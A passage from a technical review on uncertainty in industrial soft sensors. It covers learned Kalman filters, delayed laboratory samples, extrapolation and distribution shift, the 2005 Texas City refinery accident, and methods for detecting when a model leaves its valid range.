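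Learning the noise variances changes the filter least. *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation* (2026) uses networks to set the process and measurement noise variances at each step and blends their output with fixed values. The filter's covariance still describes the uncertainty in its estimate, provided that the learned variances are right.

The covariance is harder to obtain when the gain is learned. KalmanNet, the best-known example, keeps the predict-and-correct cycle but computes the gain with a recurrent network. It does not propagate a covariance, as *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) explains. *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models* (2021) recovers one from the learned gain, but only where there are at least as many measurements as states, and process models often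 have fewer. The method also relies on an identity that holds only for the optimal gain. In the scalar example, it multiplies the gain by the laboratory variance, which correctly gives 0.8 for the optimal gain of 0.8. For a gain of 0.5 it gives 0.5, although the real variance is 1.25.

Later designs produce a covariance in other ways. *Bayesian KalmanNet* (2023) samples many versions of the network and computes the covariance from the spread of their estimates, but the individual estimates are not guaranteed in general to be unbiased. Mortada and colleagues use one network for the gain and another for the noise part of Joseph's formula, and train both on the negative log-likelihood. They tested this design on 1,000 simulated series of a moving object whose measurement noise switched between two levels. At each of five overall noise levels, the average NEES was between 1.9 and 2.2, where 2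 is ideal. Cholesky-KalmanNet, an earlier design by Ko and Shafieezadeh, scored between 3.2 and 27. Mortada and colleagues attribute this to its training loss, which gave the covariance a weight of only 5%.

An ordinary Kalman filter with a single average noise variance scored 2.0 at every level in the same test. The learned filter's advantage was accuracy, with a mean squared error up to about a quarter lower. A plant that can establish its average noise variances and has a nearly linear process might therefore get calibrated variances without a learned gain.

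*Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh) combines learned noise variances with a learned correction to the gain. One network scales the engineers' noise variances by a factor of 0.1 to 50. A second adds a bounded correction $\Delta K$ to the calculated gain, and the stated covariance grows by $\Delta K\,S\,\Delta K^\top$. In the scalar example, changing the gain from 0.8 to 0.5 would raise the variance to $0.8 + 0.3^2 \times 5 = 1.25$, which matches Joseph's formula. In the chaotic system, the filter's average NEES stayed within or close to the consistent range. In a second simulation, with a hidden change in stiffness and underestimated process noise, the filter was the best of those that report a covariance but was still moderately overconfident. On recordings of 11 drone flights, where each flight was tested with a filter trained on the others, it cut the mean position error by 22.4%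 and had coverage closest to the stated level.

A filter with an unrestricted gain can follow false readings too closely. In the paper's radar simulation, about one reading in ten contained a large false offset. KalmanNet's position error was 53 m on clean readings, compared with 90 m for the unscented filter. On the false readings, KalmanNet's error rose to 355 m, the same as using the raw radar reading with no filter, while the unscented filter's error was 115 m and the proposed filter's was 93 m. In the ammonia plant, a swapped gas sample could have the same effect on a filter that had learned to follow the laboratory results closely.

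The last option is to drop the filter and train a network to estimate the state directly from the sensor history, as Reyes and colleagues do for protein content. Without the filter's covariance recursion, the uncertainty must come from the network itself or from its past errors. A late laboratory result can correct the estimate only if the designers made it an input.

Most plants could not train the learned filters as their developers did. In each of their three simulations, Ko and Shafieezadeh trained on 2,400 trajectories with known true states. A plant has laboratory values for only a few quantities, so it must either rely on a simulator, whose errors will carry over to the filter, or train on innovations (the differences between measured and predicted values), which do not reveal every wrong variance.

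### Late and irregular laboratory samples

A Kalman filter can easily handle irregular laboratory sampling by repeating the prediction step until a result arrives. A late result is harder to use because it describes the process as it was when staff drew the sample.

Hellmann, Wilms and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial to Multirate Extended Kalman Filter Design*, handle delayed measurements by storing a copy of the state estimate at the sampling time. The filter leaves this copy unchanged but tracks the covariance between the copy's error and the current estimate's error. When the measurement result arrives, the filter uses it to correct the copy directly and the current estimate through that covariance.

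Suppose the predicted variance is 4 when the plant takes the sample, the result takes eight hours, and no other result arrives in between. Two steps of process noise raise the current variance to $4 + 6.4 = 10.4$, while the covariance with the copy stays at 4. Using the result correctly gives

$$P = 10.4 - \frac{4^2}{4+1} = 7.2$$

If the software treats the old result as current, it uses a gain of 0.91 and reports a variance of 0.91, about one-eighth of the real variance of 7.26. The estimate itself is almost as good as before, so the mistake would be hard to detect from accuracy figures.

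Hellmann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 2,000-cubic-metre biogas digester with 14 states, four online measurements taken hourly, and two laboratory measurements taken about once a day and delayed by up to 36 hours. The length of the delay mattered less than errors in the model parameters or a poor starting estimate. When several samples are outstanding, the filter keeps one copy of the state for each and can accept results out of order. The tutorial sets the covariance between the copies to zero because it treats the samples as independent. The laboratory errors are independent, but the state errors at the two sampling times are not in general, so a plant should retain this covariance to avoid counting the same information twice.

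They also tried 10,000 settings of the noise variances. In 468 cases the filter ran past its time limit, usually because it had diverged. The three most accurate settings differed widely from one another. To choose the final setting, they used a score that includes the NIS and doesn't require the true state, so it could be used in a real plant.

### Quantities that no sensor can check

A filter computes a variance for every state in its model, including those the measurements cannot determine. Hellmann and colleagues removed water content from their digester model because they could determine it only by measuring it directly.

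More often, the sensors measure a combination of quantities but not each one separately. In the shift unit, estimated carbon monoxide may be too low because the catalyst has aged or because the inlet analyser reads low. Suppose each effect has a variance of 4, the two are independent and constant, and the laboratory measures only their sum. Enough results will determine the sum almost exactly. The variance of the difference between the two effects stays at 8 however many samples the plant takes, because the results contain no information about that difference.

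The filter's estimate of that difference, and the uncertainty it attaches to it, come entirely from the engineers' starting assumptions. The NIS can't reveal a wrong split between the two effects, because such an error doesn't change any predicted measurement. Checking one effect directly, for example by running a reference gas through the inlet analyser, separates the two. Until that is done, the plant can justify a stated uncertainty for the outlet gas but not for the catalyst's condition.

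### Growth over a forecast horizon

To forecast, the filter repeats the prediction step without corrections. With $a = 1$, the variance after $h$ steps is $0.8 + 3.2h$. After 20 four-hour steps it is 64.8, a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, which is too large to be useful against a limit of 0.40%. If deviations decay with $a = 0.8$, the variance levels off at $3.2/(1-0.8^2) \approx 8.9$, a standard deviation of 0.06 points.

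Persistent model error accumulates faster than random noise. Over 20 steps, independent errors of equal size add up to a total with a standard deviation $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times that of one error. If the same error repeats at every step, the factor is 20. A filter that treats a persistent error as independent noise would therefore understate the standard deviation by a factor of about 4.5 after 20 steps.

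Even if every interval is correct on its own, the forecast as a whole can fail. If the errors are independent, 20 intervals at 95% all contain the truth with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

For jointly normal errors with any correlation, the probability that all the intervals hold is between 36% and 95%. This probability matters when an operator asks whether the gas will stay within the band for the next three days, while a question about the gas at six o'clock needs only one interval.

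The simplest way to keep the chance of any miss in a 20-step forecast to at most 5% is to use a 99.75% interval at each step. Each interval then has a 0.25% chance of missing, and the chance of at least one miss cannexceed the sum of those 20 chances, however the errors at different steps are related. For normal errors, each interval is 54% wider than a 95% interval. Setting the widths by conformal prediction would take at least 399 calibration results for each step.

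Simulating whole paths reduces unnecessary width in the uncertainty band. For each path, the software draws a starting state and one set of model parameters, keeps those parameters for all 20 steps, and adds new process noise at each step. It repeats this many times, and the band is wide enough when 95% of the paths stay inside it for all 20 steps. Drawing new parameters at every step would wrongly average out parameter errors that persist from one step to the next.

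A plant with enough history can also calibrate complete forecasts, as in the earlier start-up example. For each past forecast, the engineers divide the error at every step by the standard deviation predicted for that step and record the largest ratio. Nineteen forecasts are enough for a finite 95% band if they are exchangeable with the next one. Collecting nineteen 80-hour forecasts without overlap takes about 63 days.

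Lee and colleagues say that propagating uncertainty through predictive control in manufacturing is intractable in practice, so engineers often use simplified assumptions or conservative fixed margins instead. The small filter in this example is tractable, so their objection applies mainly to nonlinear models with many states.

### Fitting an error model around any estimator

Engineers can model a black-box estimator's errors from outside. *CondUQ* (Wang, Wang and Zhan, 2026) trains a separate network to sort cases into a fixed number of groups, using the estimator's inputs and any internal values it exposes. The training loss favours groups in which the errors are close to normally distributed, and a second term stops the network from putting nearly all cases into a few groups. The method then fits a normal distribution to each group's errors on held-out data, or a mixture of normal distributions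 where a single one fits poorly. In use, the network assigns each new case to a group and reports that group's error distribution.

Their three tests, none from manufacturing, cover satellite positioning, the angle between two camera views, and a network that predicts how an object will move when pushed. In the third test, which forecasts five steps ahead, errors at different steps were positively correlated and their variance grew with the horizon, the two effects described above. By the fifth step, the standard deviation of the predicted orientation ranged from 6.12° in the best group to 99.48° in the worst. A random angle has a standard deviation of 104°, so the forecast was close to worthless in the worst group. Reporting only a single average error would have hidden this.

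The five-step results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues drew training and calibration windows at random from the same trajectories. The positioning test provides better evidence because it used data from a year later. In that test, weighting each satellite signal by its group's variance reduced position errors by 18 to 22% along the three axes compared with equal weights. A Kalman filter could similarly use such variances as values of $R$ that change with operating conditions.

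The method needs far more data than an ammonia laboratory produces. The positioning test used a million samples for six groups. At six results a day, a laboratory produces about 2,200 a year, or about 180 for each of 12 groups, before the plant sets any aside for training. Wang and colleagues also exclude inputs outside the conditions their data cover. The method would still assign a case from an untried load to one of the existing groups and give it that group's error distribution.

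## Why can a model be confident where it has no data?

If a plant has never run at a given load, no laboratory results show how large a model's errors are there. The software still displays an interval, whose width depends on how the model extrapolates beyond its data. Suppose the training record covers loads from 80 to 100%, and the plant drops to half load, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.085 percentage points. (These figures, like the others for the ammonia plant below, are invented.) Several kinds of model could give intervals that are far too narrow at half load, each for a different reason.

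### Straight lines beyond the data

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A straight path away from the data eventually enters a region and stays in it.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this property to prove a result about classifiers. A classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities. For inputs $\alpha x$ in the last region, where $\alpha$ measures the distance travelled, these are

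$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the score of the class with the steepest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, and that class's probability tends to 1 for almost every direction. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in that region. Suppose a classifier reports whether outlet carbon monoxide is above or below 0.40%, and its two scores differ by 2 at the edge of the data, which gives a confidence of 88%. If the difference grows in proportion to distance, the confidence is 98% at twice the distance and 99.97% at four times the distance, even though there are no samples at either point.

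Sensors in a plant have physical limits, so their readings never reach the infinite distance in the theorem. Hein and colleagues note that the same caveat applies to images, because pixel values are also bounded. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which add up bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data the bumps vanish, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

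The theorem doesn't cover regression, but the linear behaviour does carry over. A ReLU network that estimates carbon monoxide continues beyond the data along a straight line. If it also outputs the logarithm of its noise variance, as many such networks do, that output is a straight line too:

$$\mu(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v^\top x + a, \qquad \log \sigma^2(\alpha x) = \alpha\, w^\top x + c$$

The predicted variance therefore grows or shrinks exponentially, depending on the sign of $w^\top x$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.030 percentage points at full load and 0.025 at 80%, a network that continues this trend predicts 0.019 at half load. Its 95% intervals would contain only about 34% of the results there, even if the estimates were right on average. With the opposite trend, from 0.025 at full load to 0.030 at 80%, it would predict 0.039. Neither figure reflects the lack of data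 at half load, and a correction factor fitted between 80 and 100% load would leave both almost unchanged.

Decision trees fail in a simpler way, because they sort cases by thresholds and group together every load below the lowest one. A tree therefore returns the same estimate and interval at half load as at 80%. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) shows that tree-based intervals stay constant in this way beyond the training range. The random forest that Gao and colleagues used to predict the quality of semiconductor chemicals has the same limitation, because it averages many trees.

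### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty by how far its members' estimates lie from their average. Write each estimate as the true value plus an error $b$ that all members share and an error $d_m$ of its own. Then

$$\mu_m - \bar\mu = (y + b + d_m) - (y + b + \bar d) = d_m - \bar d$$

The shared error $b$ cancels, so the spread does not include it. Members share an error whenever the training record biases them all in the same way. Suppose the loads near 80% all occurred just after a catalyst change. Five networks could then all learn that low load means little carbon monoxide. At half load with an old catalyst, they estimate 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26%, while the outlet contains 0.45%. The standard deviation of their estimates is 0.014 percentage points, and combining it with noise of 0.03 gives a total of 0.033. The average estimate is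 wrong by more than six times this total. Adding more networks, or training each on a random part of the same record, would not remove the shared error.

Ensemble members often disagree outside their training data, because different starting weights lead to different slopes there. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks on noisy values of $y = x^3$ between −2 and 2. The spread of predictions widened, as it should, between −3 and −2 and between 2 and 3, where there was no training data. This is an easy case because it has one input and no misleading correlation. On the engineering data of Lawal and colleagues, the ensembles' uncertainty estimates ranked the errors correctly but were too small. An operator could use the spread to see which estimates are least reliable, but should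 not take the interval literally.

### A Gaussian process with the wrong length-scale

Gaussian processes are supposed to avoid this problem, since their variance grows with distance from the data. How fast it grows depends on the kernel. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the epistemic standard deviation before any data arrive and $\ell$ is the length-scale, the distance over which the outlet values remain closely linked. Take nine results at full load, with $s = 0.08$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier example. Half load is 50 percentage points of load away. With a length-scale of 20 points, the epistemic standard deviation there is back at 0.08 and the total is 0.085. With a length-scale of 200 points, the epistemic part is only 0.022 and the total 0.037. The second model treats full-load results as good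 evidence about half load.

Engineers usually choose the length-scale that makes the training data most probable, but data from a narrow range of loads may fit a length-scale of 200 about as well as one of 500. If an input never varied in the training record, the data contain no information about its length-scale. Lawal and colleagues found that choosing the kernel on training data changed coverage outside the training range by up to 47 percentage points, in either direction. Some of their Gaussian processes reached full coverage there, but with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the predicted quantity.

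### Feature collapse

A neural network computes its output from intermediate quantities called features, and training can discard information that did not help on the training data. Feature collapse occurs when the network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one.

Suppose operators always raised the steam flow in proportion to the gas flow. The two readings then carried the same information, so the network may have put all its weight on the gas flow. Later a steam valve sticks half closed. Less steam leaves more carbon monoxide unconverted, and this combination of readings never occurred in training. But if the network ignores the steam flow, its features stay the same, and so does everything computed from them, including a learned variance or the variance from a Gaussian process placed on top of the network. An ensemble might do better, because other members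 may have divided the weight between gas and steam differently.

Some indirect evidence of this effect comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared dropout throughout a network with dropout only before its last layer. The last-layer version was less uncertain on unfamiliar data. On distorted images, last-layer methods did worse than a network with no uncertainty method. Feature collapse would produce this pattern, though other causes could too.

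### What changes in a plant

A distribution shift can affect the inputs, the quantity of interest or the relation between them. In an input shift, or covariate shift, the distribution of readings $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between readings and outlet gas, stays the same. In a target shift, the distribution of the quantity of interest, $p(y)$, changes. In concept drift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. These shifts often occur together in practice, as in the factory data of Choi and colleagues, where both the readings and the wafer measurements drifted.

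Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, list sensor drift, feedstock changes, maintenance and switches of control policy as events after which a validated soft sensor can go wrong. New samples, laboratory analysis and retraining may then take hours or days, and in the meantime biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules. In the ammonia plant, the main causes might appear as follows:

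| Cause | Example | Do the inputs look unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed input sensor | The steam-flow reading freezes at its last value | Not at first, since the value is a normal one |
| Drifting input sensor | The inlet gas analyser slowly starts to read low | Hardly, while the reading stays in its usual range |
| New feedstock | The gas brings an impurity that none of the 26 instruments measures | Only if other components change too |
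| Catalyst ageing | The same readings now go with more carbon monoxide | Slightly or not at all |
| Maintenance | A technician replaces a thermocouple, and its offset changes | A small step overnight |
| Start-up | Temperatures and flows are still moving | Yes |

A drifting sensor can bias the estimate even while its readings stay well inside their normal range. If the estimate falls by 0.05 percentage points for each point that the inlet analyser loses, a downward drift of two points makes the estimate 0.10 percentage points too low. That error is about three times the standard deviation stated at normal load, but the stated uncertainty barely changes because the reading still looks ordinary.

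Gao and colleagues could easily see the supplier's move in the inputs. When they reduced the raw-material measurements to two combined variables, batches from before and after the move formed two clusters with little overlap. Without retraining, many prediction errors after the move exceeded the distance between the control limits, and some exceeded twice that distance. Retraining every five batches removed about 80% of the out-of-range predictions.

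### A changed relation behind normal inputs

Catalyst ageing is harder to notice. Suppose the 26 readings have exactly the same distribution in May as in January, but the outlet now averages 0.45% instead of 0.30%. An alarm rule $A$ that uses only the readings is some function of $x$, so

$$P_{\text{May}}(A(X) = 1) = P_{\text{January}}(A(X) = 1)$$

If the rule gives a false alarm on 1% of days with fresh catalyst, it also gives an alarm on only 1% of days with aged catalyst. No other rule can do better, because the difference between the two months shows only in the outlet gas. Only a laboratory result, or another measurement that responds to the outlet gas, can detect it. The same argument applies to any uncertainty that a model computes from its inputs, whether from an ensemble, a Gaussian process or a weighted conformal method. In the weighted method, all the weights would be equal and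 the interval would not change.

In a real shift reactor, the readings would probably change a little. The reaction releases 41.1 kJ per mole, so leaving another 0.15% of the gas unconverted would release about 62 joules less heat per mole of gas. With a heat capacity of roughly 33 joules per mole per °C, the outlet would be about 2 °C cooler. A thermocouple could detect that, but ordinary changes in load or inlet temperature could easily hide it. How close catalyst ageing comes to the worst case therefore depends on the plant's instruments and how steadily the plant runs.

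### How closing the loop changes the data

A model also meets new data when its own estimates start to influence the plant. Suppose an unmeasured disturbance $d$ in the feed raises the outlet carbon monoxide, and operators respond with extra steam $u$, expressed as the reduction in carbon monoxide that it causes. If they compensate for half of each disturbance,

$$u = 0.5\,d, \qquad y = d - u = 0.5\,d = u$$

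In the plant record, carbon monoxide is high whenever the steam flow is high. A model trained on this record learns that one more unit of steam goes with one more unit of carbon monoxide, although each unit of steam removes one. With no other noise, the fit is perfect and the stated uncertainty is close to zero. The estimates remain correct as long as the operators keep adjusting the steam in the same way.

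The plant then lets software set the steam flow. The model predicts that cutting the flow by one unit will lower carbon monoxide by one unit, so the software makes the cut, but carbon monoxide rises by one unit instead. The prediction fails because the recorded relation between steam and carbon monoxide depended on how people chose the steam flow, even though every instrument works and the chemistry has not changed. Searching many settings for the one with the best prediction would add a separate error.

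A change of control policy poses less risk to some estimators. Ma and colleagues tested their penicillin models on batches under feedback control, and the best one stayed fairly well calibrated. Those models estimate phenylacetic acid from a light spectrum that the acid directly affects, and a controller does not change that optical effect. The ammonia model is at greater risk because it infers the outlet gas partly from variables that operators adjust.

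A good controller also limits what the plant can learn later. If it holds the estimate at 0.30%, nearly all new laboratory samples come from conditions where the model estimates 0.30%, so they provide little information about how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Tests under shift

The best-known early test, by Ovadia and colleagues, covered images, text and online advertisements. For two of the image tasks, they used 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. Accuracy and the quality of the stated uncertainty declined with every method as the test data shifted further from the training data. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. With most methods, models trained on handwritten digits gave high-confidence answers for images that were not digits.

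Their results show that recalibration can fail when the data shift. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores by one number fitted on held-out data, much as the single correction factor rescales a regression model's standard deviations. It worked well on unshifted data and under mild shifts, but its calibration error increased significantly as the shift grew. On the advertising data, it gave worse probabilities under shift than no correction did. Ensembles of ten networks were the most robust to shift overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

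All of these tasks were classification, and most of the shifts were artificial. Lawal and colleagues' test is more relevant to a plant because they predicted continuous quantities on seven public engineering datasets and split training from test data along a physical variable. In their mild shift, the test conditions still overlapped the training data, but in their hard shift, the test data for five datasets lay entirely outside the training range, for example with older concrete, hotter weather at a power plant or faster ships. For the other two, the test data came from a turbofan fault absent from the training data and from an air-quality sensor's first winter.

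Twelve methods were tuned on the training conditions only, with a target coverage of 95%. On unshifted data, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. Under the hard shift, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always give a finite interval fell to between 40% and 75%. Coverage fell most where prediction errors had grown most, which suggests that the intervals did not widen enough to account for the larger errors. Even under the mild shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average.

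The twelfth method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, covered close to 95% of the points for which it gave a finite interval, but it gave no finite interval for 85% of the hard-shift points. Supplying the exact weights did not help, because too few calibration results resembled the new conditions. On the concrete data, the method covered only 67% of the few points with finite intervals.

Unlike Ovadia and colleagues, Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked under hard shift. Seven datasets are too few to rule out moderate differences, but operators should not assume that an ensemble will protect a plant at an untried load. Improvements from tuning on the training conditions were almost uncorrelated with improvements under hard shift (0.04). None of the datasets records a chemical plant under feedback control, so they don't test the effects of closing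 the loop.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. No learned model was involved, but the accident is relevant because operators relied on a believable but badly wrong reading from an instrument after the liquid had moved outside its measuring range. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs what the control room displayed.

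Operators were starting up a distillation tower 170 feet tall. Its level transmitter covered a span of only about 5 feet within the bottom 9 feet. Feed entered at about 20,000 barrels a day while the valve for the heavy product at the bottom stayed closed. The displayed level fell as the real one rose:

| Time | Displayed level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
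| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

Ten minutes later, liquid flowed over the top of the tower. The control board operator had believed the falling level reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower heated up. A separate high-level alarm had failed to sound during the night, which he took as confirmation. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for years. Another alarm had been active since 3:09 a.m., but operators routinely filled the tower past that alarm's set point during start-up.

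Comparing inflow with outflow could have exposed the error. At the stated feed rate, roughly 2,600 barrels entered between 9:51 a.m., when start-up resumed, and 12:59 p.m., when heavy product began to leave. The control system showed inflow and outflow on different screens and did not calculate a material balance. The outflow reading was also wrong. It showed about 4,100 barrels a day when probably nothing was leaving, but even that was only a fifth of the feed rate.

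The case is good evidence that a plausible value with a plausible trend can mislead an experienced crew, and that a backup that fails silently can add to their confidence. It doesn't show how often learned estimators fail this way or whether a stated interval would have helped. An interval based on the transmitter's past errors in normal operation would probably have been narrow.

The reading was one of several causes. The crew departed from the start-up procedure, which called for automatic control of the level valve, and received poor information at the change of shift. In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), the CSB also points to budget cuts, staff reductions and fatigue, with some employees in key roles working 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. All the deaths occurred in or around contractor trailers that BP had placed near process areas,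 as close as 121 feet from the unit.

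## Can a plant detect that a model has left its valid range?

A model's valid range is the set of operating conditions where evidence supports its estimates and stated uncertainty. Outside that range, an estimate can be wrong and still look normal, as the level reading at Texas City did, so the plant needs checks that run alongside the model. Checks on current sensor readings respond immediately, but some failures show up only in a batch of readings or in laboratory results.

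### Checks on the current readings

The simplest check sets upper and lower limits for each sensor's reading and a limit on how fast it may change. If the training record covers loads from 80 to 100%, a lower limit of 80% catches the move to half load immediately. Requiring a minimum amount of variation catches a frozen flow meter, because a working meter's reading always varies slightly. But limits on single sensors can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary readings, such as a normal gas flow with the low steam flow that a sticking valve causes.

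Principal component analysis can detect such combinations. Engineers scale every reading to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then find the few directions in which the training readings vary most. A new set of readings $x$ has a coordinate $t_j$ along each of these $r$ directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the point that the coordinates describe. Two statistics measure how unusual the readings are:

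$$T^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SPE} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training data along direction $j$. Hotelling's $T^2$ is large if the readings have moved unusually far in a direction in which the training data also varied. The squared prediction error (SPE) is large if the readings break the usual relations between sensors.

A simple example uses only gas flow and steam flow, with an invented correlation of 0.98, and keeps the one direction in which they rise and fall together. If the training data are normally distributed, 99% of cases have a $T^2$ below 6.6, and 99% have an SPE below 0.13. At half load, with both flows seven standard deviations below their averages, $T^2$ is about 49 and the SPE is zero. If the steam flow alone falls by two standard deviations, $T^2$ is 1, but the SPE is 2, which is 15 times its 99% limit.

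With a 99% limit, 1% of normal readings trigger an alarm. At one check a minute, that is about 14 false alarms a day for each statistic. Waiting for ten exceedances in a row removes most of the isolated false alarms but delays detection by about ten minutes.

Both statistics assume roughly linear relations. For a neural network, engineers can instead measure distance in its feature space. If $\phi(x)$ are the features, and $m$ and $\Sigma$ are their mean and covariance on the training data, the squared distance is

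$$d^2 = (\phi(x)-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-m)$$

Readings that do not affect the estimate then cause fewer alarms. Feature collapse can keep this distance small even when a steam valve is stuck, so the SPE of the raw readings is still worth computing.

A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the training data without needing examples of anything outside it. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) computes

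$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x) - \rho$$

and rejects $x$ if the result is negative. The kernel $k$ measures similarity to training case $x_i$, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the threshold $\rho$ so that about a chosen share of the training data, say 1%, falls outside. The boundary can follow several separate operating regimes. With many inputs, though, the data become sparse and the boundary less reliable.

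### Rejected readings and missed faults

Mohammadi and colleagues measured what such rejection costs in fault diagnosis. Their networks predict one signal from others, and a large gap between the measured and predicted values indicates a fault. Since the gap means little under unfamiliar conditions, the software draws no conclusion there. Their own method identifies those conditions by disagreement within an ensemble, and they compared it with a one-class SVM from earlier work. They trained on fault-free data only and set both checks to reject about 1% of it. The table gives false alarms first, then missed detections, in per cent:

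| System | No check | Ensemble check | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two water tanks (simulated) | 9.1 / 23.0 | 2.2 / 43.8 | 1.8 / 45.0 |
| Urea dosing in a truck exhaust | 4.7 / 64.0 | 4.0 / 72.9 | 3.2 / 66.2 |
| Air path of a petrol engine | 0.7 / 58.0 | 0.4 / 67.3 | 0.7 / 64.3 |

These figures are averages over individual detectors, each of which should respond to some faults and ignore others. In the tank system, the SVM cut false alarms to a fifth of their previous level but nearly doubled missed detections. When all the detectors were combined, missed faults rose only from 15.1% to 17.7%. The chance of a false alarm in a healthy system was 1.2% with or without the SVM, so it mainly helped tell one fault from another. On the engine, the SVM did not help with this and led to more missed faults.

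The trade-off arises because faults also make readings unfamiliar. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that rejecting unfamiliar readings could make fault detection worse if critical faults look like outliers. In the ammonia plant, an unusual combination of gas and steam flow may be the first sign of a stuck valve, so software that silently discards it would hide the fault.

### Comparing batches of readings

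A slowly drifting analyser may never produce an unusual reading, but a batch of its readings will have a different distribution from the training record. SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classifiers, monitors such differences, and later work extended it to regression and time series. One of its measures is the Wasserstein distance, which for a single sensor is the area between two cumulative curves:

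$$W = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left|F_{\text{new}}(z) - F_{\text{train}}(z)\right|dz$$

If the inlet analyser starts to read two points low and nothing else changes, $W$ is 2 points, apart from sampling error. To judge whether a distance is large, the software draws many random samples from the training data. The p-value is the fraction of these samples that lie at least as far from the full training record as the new batch does.

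A test that compares a new batch with random samples from the training record can flag normal operation in a plant. Suppose the training loads are spread evenly from 80 to 100%. A steady day at 90% is well inside that range, but its distance from the record is 5 points. A day with loads spread evenly from 85 to 105% is the same distance from the record, even though a quarter of it is outside the range. The test would flag both days, because random samples from the record never look like a steady day. Engineers can avoid this false alarm by comparing the new batch with unbroken stretches of the record of the same length.

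*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) feeds SafeML's result into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. The test case is a simulated convoy whose speed depends on a neural network that recognises traffic signs. SafeML compares each image's pixel values with those of training images of the predicted sign, and flags the image if the p-value for any of the three colour channels is 0.01 or less. The Bayesian network combines this flag with speed, distance between vehicles and sensor quality to give probabilities for six states, from fully safe to critical failure of the model.

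The critical state had a probability of 4.1% when there was no flag and the speed was below the recognised limit. A flag raised it to 54.1%, even with the other readings normal. Without SafeML, the Bayesian network gave the same probabilities whether or not the sign had been misread. In the listed cases, SafeML flagged eight images, two of which the model had classified correctly. The paper treats these false alarms as harmless because the vehicles only become more cautious. It also reports some missed failures but no overall rate for either type of error, and the tests involved no industrial process.

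A plant would need both rates to interpret a flag. Suppose that the model is outside its valid range on 2% of days, and that the test flags 90% of those days and 3% of the others (invented figures). The probability that a flagged day is a real problem is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.90}{0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.03} \approx 0.38$$

so about six flags in ten are false. A Bayesian network can raise or lower this figure with other evidence, such as recent maintenance on the analyser.

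### Tracking errors against the laboratory

An ageing catalyst may leave the readings unchanged, so the plant also has to compare its estimates with laboratory results. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small errors that would each pass unnoticed. Let $y_i$ be the laboratory result minus the estimate, divided by the normal standard deviation of that difference. The chart for underestimates is

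$$C_i = \max\left(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k\right)$$

and it gives an alarm when $C_i$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A second sum, with the sign of $y_i$ reversed, covers overestimates. The usual settings are a reference value of $k = 0.5$ and a threshold of $h = 5$. If the estimates become too low by one standard deviation, each result adds 0.5 on average, so the sum needs about ten results to reach 5.

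The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the exact averages for most of the table below, and the software company JMP gives the one for a quarter of a standard deviation. The last column assumes one sample every eight hours:

| Bias, in standard deviations | Average number of samples to an alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 155 days |
| 0.25 | 139 | 46 days |
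| 0.5 | 38 | 13 days |
| 1 | 10.4 | 3.5 days |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.3 days |
| 3 | 2.6 | 21 hours |

The laboratory's analysis time adds to this delay. A simple chart that alarms only when a single error exceeds three standard deviations would take 44 samples, or about 15 days, to detect a bias of one standard deviation.

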